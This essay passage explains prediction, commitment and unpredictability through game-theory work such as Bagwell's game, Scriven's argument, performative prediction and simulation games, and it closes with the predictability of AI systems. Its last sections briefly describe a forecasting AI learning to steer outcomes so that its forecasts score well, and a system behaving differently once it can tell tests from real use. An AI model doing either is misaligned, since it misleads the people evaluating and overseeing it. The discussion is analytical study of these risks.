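The mixed equilibrium exists, but firms may not reach it. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage*, studied Bagwell's game under many models of learning and evolution, and almost all of them allowed the outcome in which the leader has no advantage. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the effort of looking lowers the follower's payoff even slightly, the leader earns no more than if nobody could see him. A follower who is already sure what she would see has no reason to make that effort. But Pelosse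 (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment in contests where the follower can give up some payoff for a more precise signal.

Bagwell's result is also fragile, because it requires the rival to be certain of what the leader will do. Suppose 2% of leaders build normal factories by mistake. A report of a normal factory is now right about two times in three, so the rival should believe it and build a normal one too. The other leaders then earn 4.98 by building large and only 4.02 by building normal, so they don't need to randomise. *The Fragility of Commitment* likewise finds that commitment regains its value when players are less than fully rational. Slight noise is therefore unlikely to destroy a real leader's advantage if followers have seen leaders make both choices.

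### Why the thresholds differ

The same formula covers every case in the table. The temptation is T − R, or what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. The harm is P − S, or what she loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. The gain from cooperation is R − P. For Bagwell's leader, building large counts as cooperating, and a small rival counts as a cooperative partner.

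| Case | Temptation | Harm | Gain from cooperation | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 50.05% |
| Cooperating costs 1 and gives 10 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 55% |
| Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 71% |
| Frank's experiment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Bagwell's leader | 1 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Two studies by Sparks and colleagues | 1.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 84% |

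If temptation and harm are tiny compared with the gain from cooperation, almost any accuracy above 50% is enough. If they are large, even a very good reader may not be accurate enough. Equal increases in temptation and harm raise the threshold by the same amount, as long as Bob reads cooperators and defectors equally well. Starting from payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold rises from 71% to 82% if the temptation payoff increases from 5 to 9, or if the payoff for cooperating with a defector falls from 0 to −4.

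The two changes have different effects if Bob recognises one type better than the other, say 95% of cooperators but only 70% of defectors. When defecting against a cooperator yields 9, defectors average 3.4 and cooperators 2.85, because Bob mistakes 30% of defectors for cooperators. When cooperating with a defector yields −4 instead, defectors average 2.2 and cooperators 2.65, because Bob mistakes only 5% of cooperators for defectors. Sparks and colleagues found that people also predict cooperation more often than it happens. Such trusting readers suit cooperators best where being mistaken for a defector would be very harmful but cheating gains little.

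## Where does near-perfect prediction break down?

A one-boxer in Newcomb's problem gains when the predictor predicts her choice correctly, and so does a cooperator whose partner cooperates only with cooperators. Neither has a reason to be hard to predict. A footballer taking a penalty has one, because she wants the goalkeeper to dive the wrong way. If she could find out which way he expected her to shoot, she could prove him wrong by shooting elsewhere.

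### Doing the opposite

Suppose Alice can take the train or the bus to work. The train is worth 3 dollars more to her, but Bob has to pay her 10 dollars if he fails to predict which one she takes. If he tells her his prediction before she chooses, she will take the other one, and he will be wrong however much he knows about her.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that keeping the prediction secret may not help Bob. The argument needs three assumptions:

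- Alice gains more by surprising Bob than she loses by taking the option she likes less.
- She knows all the information that he is using.
- She has time to work out what it implies before she has to choose.

If the information implied that Alice would take the train, she could work this out as well as Bob could, and she would take the bus. So the information must imply either a false prediction or none. Bob can't avoid this by reversing his first answer, because Alice will work out whichever answer he settles on.

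Scriven accepted that someone could explain Alice's choice afterwards, and he didn't conclude that it has no cause. People other than Bob may also be able to predict it. Carol, who is watching them both, can do so by reversing Bob's prediction, as long as Alice either doesn't know what Carol knows or doesn't mind Carol being right. Scriven noted that, in general, an agent with n options can defeat at most n − 1 predictors.

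In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson (1966) found that this argument relies on a hidden assumption that Alice and Bob can both finish their calculations. Bob has to work out what Alice will do, including how she will calculate his prediction. Alice has to repeat his calculation, including the part about hers, so the more one of them calculates, the more the other has to. If each needs a minute longer than the other, they can't both finish.

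Suppose Alice and Bob are both computer programs, and Alice wants to do the opposite of what Bob predicts. Alice runs a copy of Bob to find out his prediction, and Bob runs a copy of Alice to make it, so each copy starts another copy and neither reaches an answer. Now suppose Alice gives up after an hour and takes the train. If Bob has more than an hour, he can watch his copy of her give up and correctly predict the train. If he has less time than she does, he will have to guess, and she can run her copy of him until it guesses, then do the opposite.

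For any particular Alice there could be a Bob with enough time to predict her, and for any particular Bob there could be an Alice with enough time to avoid him. Scriven wanted to show the stronger claim that there could be an Alice whom no Bob could predict. Lewis and Richardson considered an Alice who puts off her choice until she has finished calculating, however long that takes. But if she can have unlimited time, so can Bob, and they might both calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson don't accept that this is possible even in principle.

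Their reply works only if the prediction is secret, since Alice doesn't have to calculate anything if she can see what Bob predicted. In the version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent box, an agent could take both boxes if she sees the million and only the empty one if she doesn't, so the predictor will be wrong about her whatever it predicts. She gives up $1,000 when the box is empty, so few people would play like this, but a predictor could be near-perfect in this version only if hardly anyone did.

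### Can a published forecast come true?

People can make a forecast wrong by reacting to it, even when they aren't trying to. Suppose a traffic service publishes the share of drivers it expects to use a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge when they expect it to be busy, so that a forecast of p leads to an actual share of 1 − p. If the service forecasts 30%, then 70% of drivers use the bridge, but if it corrects the forecast to 70%, only 30% do.

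In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this problem makes correct public forecasts of the economy impossible. But a forecast of 50% for the bridge would come true. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes continuously with the forecast. Herbert Simon published a similar proof about election forecasts the same year.

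Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give a simple version of the proof in *Performative Prediction*. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows a forecast of p, with both between 0 and 1. R(0) can't be below 0 and R(1) can't be above 1, so the difference R(p) − p is at least zero when p is 0 and at most zero when p is 1. If R is continuous, the difference must be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true.

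The proof doesn't give a method for finding this forecast. Correcting the last mistake won't always work, as the bridge shows, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, explained to a critic that their theorem doesn't depend on that method working. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a more recent theorem showing that repeated correction succeeds, roughly, when people respond weakly enough to the forecast. For the bridge, this would mean that a one-percentage-point increase in the forecast changes the share of drivers by less than one point.

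The forecaster also has to know how many people will believe the forecast (Palacio-Vera, 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*). Suppose half of the drivers ignore the traffic service, and 80% of those use the bridge. The correct forecast is then 60% instead of 50%. When a forecast has to be right on average in an uncertain economy, a correct one may not exist. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that this can happen even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

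Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if announced. If depositors withdraw their money when they expect others to, a trusted analyst may be right whether she predicts that a bank will collapse or that it will survive. Palacio-Vera finds that in groups like this, where everyone does what they expect others to do, a fully believed forecaster can make correct public predictions even when a correct private one is impossible. Her record might be near-perfect, but only because people act on her predictions.

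### Accurate because the forecast changed the outcome

Schools that predict which students will drop out often give extra help to everyone whose score is below a cutoff. A tiny change in the score can then change what happens to the student. Because the outcome doesn't vary continuously with the forecast, Grunberg and Modigliani's proof doesn't apply.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can still be calibrated in such cases if they can randomize their forecasts. In Perdomo's main example, an event becomes one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if it is more than 50%, so no fixed forecast is correct. But suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between announcing 50% and announcing very slightly more than 50%. The event then happens about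 51% of the time after the first announcement and 49% of the time after the second. On average it happens half the time, as predicted, and the errors are visible only to someone who checks the two nearly identical forecasts separately.

Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can find such forecasts without knowing in advance how people respond. She has to try out forecasts and observe the results, and her error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations. This is about as fast as she could learn to make calibrated forecasts of something her forecasts didn't affect.

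But in the example these forecasts are useless. They are always about 50% and the event happens half the time, so their Brier score is 0.25, the same as for someone who knows nothing. If the forecaster always announced 0% instead, the event would happen only 1% of the time. She would be slightly miscalibrated, but her Brier score would be 0.01.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning what people are like from steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Both can improve a predictor's record, so a record of 99% doesn't show that the predictor could have foreseen what people would do if left alone. An AI system trained to make accurate forecasts might therefore learn to make whichever forecast produces the most predictable result. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) discusses an alternative, in which training repeatedly moves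 the forecast towards the outcome that the last forecast produced. If the forecast settles, it comes true, and where it settles depends on where training started rather than on which outcome would score best.

### When the predictor is too simple

Even if nobody hears the predictions, a predictor may be too simple for what it has to predict. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) considers predictors that are given a sequence of zeros and ones and predict each next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. It can have unlimited time, memory and data.

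For every such predictor, there is a sequence that it always gets wrong. A program can produce this sequence by running the predictor on the digits so far and writing down the opposite of its prediction. This is Alice's strategy, but it doesn't require an agent with goals, and the program is only slightly longer than the predictor. If the predictor guesses at random, the program can estimate which digit it is less likely to choose and write that one, so the predictor is right no more than about half the time.

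Legg measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. For example, it would need roughly a million bits to learn every sequence that a program of a million bits or less could generate. If it were much shorter, a program within that limit could run the predictor and always output the opposite of its prediction, generating a sequence the predictor can't learn.

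Complex things can still be easy to predict. Legg gives the example of a long random string followed by zeros forever. However complex the string is, a predictor that always predicts zero will be right about every digit after it. Similarly, a café owner may know exactly what a regular customer will order, even though the human brain is extremely complex. Legg's theorem is about predictors that have to handle every sequence up to some complexity, which few real predictors need to do.

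David Wolpert has an even broader result, which he and Benford describe as proving that any prediction algorithm must fail on at least one task. In the simplest example, a program has to predict, by answering yes or no, whether its own answer will be no, and either answer is wrong. But an algorithm that fails at one task could still be right about everything anyone wants to know, and Wolpert and Benford say the result doesn't resolve Newcomb's problem.

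A predictor can also be useful without representing the agent correctly. The forum post *more on predicting agents* imagines an agent whose actions follow a polynomial of some degree and a predictor that can only use polynomials of a lower degree. Suppose the agent's action is x², with x between 0 and 1, and the predictor can only use straight lines. It can be exactly right for at most two values of x, but the line x − 1/8 is never off by more than 1/8. If all that matters is whether the action is above one half, the line gives the right answer for 92% of the values of x.

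### Does predicting one choice require a whole copy?

In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that anyone who can reliably predict an agent's choice in Newcomb's problem must be able to predict everything else about him, and must therefore be running a copy of him. Aaronson imagines an agent who is annoyed by the predictor and thinks of a counsellor at a childhood summer camp who once told him off for hiding candy bars. The agent counts the letters in the camp's name, the counsellor's name and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To foresee this, a predictor would have to know about the camp, and since the agent could have used any other memory, it would have to know about those too.

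Readers objected that the predictor has to foresee only one choice, and that people can't really base a decision on just anything. The objection is convincing if the predictor is allowed some mistakes. Most people choose for ordinary reasons, such as finding one of the standard arguments more persuasive, and a predictor could do well by finding out which argument each person prefers. It would do badly with people who decide by counting letters, but if they were 1% of the players and it could only guess their choices, they would lower its accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Aaronson's argument is much stronger against a predictor that has to be right about everyone, including people who are trying to be hard to predict.

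### Tossing a coin

Alice could avoid all this calculation by tossing a coin. Bob would then be right half the time, however clever he was. If she had ten equally good options and chose at random, he would be right one time in ten. Scriven suggested using a quantum device, since someone with enough information could in principle predict a coin or a die. If Bob has limited computing power, Alice could also use a formula whose results look random and take too long for him to work out.

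Nozick excluded coin tossers from Newcomb's problem by adding a rule that the predictor leaves the closed box empty if it expects the agent to choose randomly. Someone who tosses a coin then gets either nothing or $1,000, so she averages $500, which is less than she would get by taking both boxes. To apply this rule, the predictor has to foresee that she will toss a coin, but not how it will land.

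Aaronson suggests another rule. If the agent will take one box with probability p, the predictor puts the million in the closed box with probability p as well. Her expected payoff is then

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p),

which is highest when she always takes one box. An agent who tosses a fair coin expects $500,500. The predictor is right about her only half the time, but it has predicted her probability exactly, and that is enough to make coin tossing a bad idea.

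It would be a mistake for the predictor to act only on an agent's more likely choice. An agent who took one box 51% of the time would then always find the million, and she would also get the extra $1,000 in the 49% of cases where she took both. So when an agent can randomise, a good predictor should give a probability for each choice and act on those probabilities.

### Is it worth simulating a robot that tosses coins?

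An exact probability isn't always so useful to the person who has it. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a lender, Alice, who is deciding whether to trust Bob with $100,000. Bob acts through a robot, the paper's term for any AI system. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each make $20,000. If it defects, Bob keeps her money. If Alice walks out, neither of them gains or loses anything. Without any way to predict the robot, she should walk out, because Bob does best by building one that defects.

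Now suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot before she decides. If the simulation shows her exactly what the robot will do, both she and Bob can benefit. Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed this in a 2023 paper for a wide class of games that depend on trust. In one equilibrium of this game, Alice runs the simulation 80% of the time and otherwise trusts Bob without checking, while Bob sends a robot that defects 2% of the time. She averages $17,600 and he averages $20,000. The robot has to defect occasionally because otherwise Alice would stop paying for simulations, and then Bob would send a robot that always defects.

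The result changes if the robot makes random choices that Alice can't predict. She can then learn from the simulation only how likely the robot is to cooperate. Trusting it is worthwhile if this probability is at least 100/120, or 83.3%. Bob knows this, so he has no reason to send a robot that cooperates more often. At 83.3%, Alice expects to gain nothing by trusting the robot, so she would lose the $2,000 she spent on the simulation. She therefore won't run it, and without it she should walk out.

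Alice's forecast in this case is perfectly calibrated and free of error, but it doesn't help her. The fruit grower's forecasts helped when they moved the probability of frost well past the point at which she would change her mind. No one controls the probability of frost, but Bob can set the robot's probability at exactly Alice's threshold and keep everything she would have gained. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation can't help in any game where the robot sees the other player's move before acting.

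It can help if Alice has a good alternative to trusting the robot completely. Suppose she can register the business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks, and the robot can't tell whether she has. With this option, she makes $10,000 if it cooperates and loses only $25,000 if it defects, so she prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88% of the time. Bob gains much more from full trust, so he has a reason to meet this higher standard. In the resulting equilibrium, Alice averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200.

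Whether Alice can foresee a random choice depends on whether it happens before she runs her simulation. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with rock, paper, scissors. If Bob's robot picks its move with an internal random number generator, and the simulation reveals only probabilities, Alice learns that each move has a one in three chance, which doesn't help her. But suppose Bob picks at random from three robots, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. His move is just as random as before, but he has chosen the robot before Alice simulates it, so she will win every time.

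### Agents who could go either way

An agent can be unpredictable without meaning to be. Someone who is almost equally drawn to two options may choose between them because of a passing mood or a sound in the street. Suppose her choice depends on how strongly she leans towards one option plus some random noise that follows a bell curve. A predictor that knows her leaning exactly, but not the noise, should always predict the option she leans towards. The predictor will be right 84% of the time if her leaning equals the standard deviation of the noise, but only 54% of the time if her leaning is a tenth as large.

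How often the predictor is right overall depends on how many people are nearly undecided. If leanings also follow a bell curve, centred on no preference, its accuracy is

½ + arctan(s)/π,

where s is the spread of the leanings divided by the spread of the noise. When s is 3, the predictor is right about 90% of the time, and when s is 10, about 97%. For an accuracy of 99%, people's leanings would have to vary about 32 times as much as the noise. A near-perfect predictor therefore needs more than complete knowledge of what people prefer. It also needs a question on which very few of them are close to undecided.

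People's choices in Newcomb's problem may be easier to predict than their answers to most questions, because so many people find the answer obvious. Those who find both arguments compelling would be harder to predict. An undecided agent may not care much which option she chooses, but the choice may matter a great deal to other people, as when a juror who is close to undecided could send someone to prison or set him free.

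### A hundred steps in a row

A predictor that is right 99% of the time can still be unreliable over a long series of choices. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets 100 choices in a row right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 69 choices, it is more likely than not to have made at least one mistake.

| Accuracy per step | All of 10 steps right | All of 100 steps right | All of 1,000 steps right |
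|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The mistakes might not be independent. Suppose a predictor faces a series of 100 choices from each person. If it is always right about 99% of people and always wrong about the rest, it will get the whole series right for 99% of people. If it makes exactly one mistake in each series, it will never get a whole series right. Its accuracy per choice is 99% in both cases, so that figure alone doesn't determine how often it will predict a long series correctly.

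Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes. A chess player may predict her opponent's next move correctly 99% of the time when she can see the board. But if she tries to predict the whole game in advance and gets the fifth move wrong, she will be thinking about the wrong position from then on. If she can look at the board after each move, she only needs to predict the next one, and one wrong guess in a hundred may not matter. Small errors grow for a different reason in chaotic systems, but looking again after each step helps there too.

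An agent might not need to predict individual moves. Someone watching a chess program play a beginner can't predict the program's 20th move but can be almost certain that the program will win.

### How predictable are AI systems?

Kovařík and colleagues point out that an AI system's code determines its behaviour, so someone with access to the code can study it or run a copy. Nobody can do this with a person. During its own training, the program that beat KataGo had this kind of access to KataGo's neural network.

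But running a copy doesn't always reveal what the original will do. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose a model answers yes to a question 90% of the time and no 10% of the time. Someone who runs one copy and predicts that the original will give the same answer will be right only 82% of the time, because either run could produce the rarer answer. If she runs many copies and predicts the most common answer, she will be right 90% of the time. To do better, she would need to know the random numbers that the original will use. If the operator fixes these in advance and shares them, she can predict the original's answer as reliably as Alice can predict the move of a robot that always plays rock.

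Even when an operator turns sampling off, so that the software always picks the most likely word, two runs may differ. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A model does billions of such additions, and their order can depend on the hardware or on how many other requests the computer is handling. The differences are tiny, so they usually change which word is picked only when two words are almost equally likely.

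Even rare differences add up over a long answer. If rounding has a 0.1% chance of changing the choice of each word, two 1,000-word answers have about a 37% chance of being identical. Once one word differs, the model calculates all later probabilities from a different text. But two answers can recommend the same thing in different words, so someone who only needs to predict the recommendation may still be able to do so.

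The copy also has to receive the same input as the original. This is easy when the input is a single question, but much harder when an AI agent works for hours, reads web pages and exchanges messages with people, because a predictor then also has to predict the contents of the pages and what the people will write. Asking a model what it would do in a situation may also produce a different answer from running a copy in that situation, because the question is a different input.

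### From tests to real use

Developers usually want to predict how often a system will behave badly, rather than exactly what it will say. They can estimate this by running the system on test cases, but they need a great many to measure rare behaviour. Suppose a system does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 test conversations will not reveal it, but it will happen about 100 times in a million real conversations. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, developers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

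Someone who predicted that this system would never do anything dangerous would be right about 99.99% of conversations but would miss every dangerous one.

These figures assume that the tests resemble real use. Suppose a system refuses 99% of dangerous requests in tests, but 5% of real dangerous requests are of a kind the tests didn't include, and it refuses only half of those. It will then fail on about 3.5% of dangerous requests instead of 1%. If people learn which requests work, they will use them more often, and the failure rate could rise towards 50%. Something like this happened to the defended Go programs when new attackers trained against them.

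A system might also behave differently because it is in a test. If it can tell tests from real use, its test results may be a poor guide to what it will do elsewhere, however many tests there are. The system only has to respond to some difference between tests and real use that its developers overlooked. It doesn't have to be trying to prove anyone wrong, as Alice was with the train and the bus.

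How predictable an AI system is depends partly on what its owner wants. Kovařík and colleagues note that if Bob wants Alice to trust his robot, he might make it easier to understand or even help pay for the simulation. If their interests conflict, he might hide how it works or make its design confusing.
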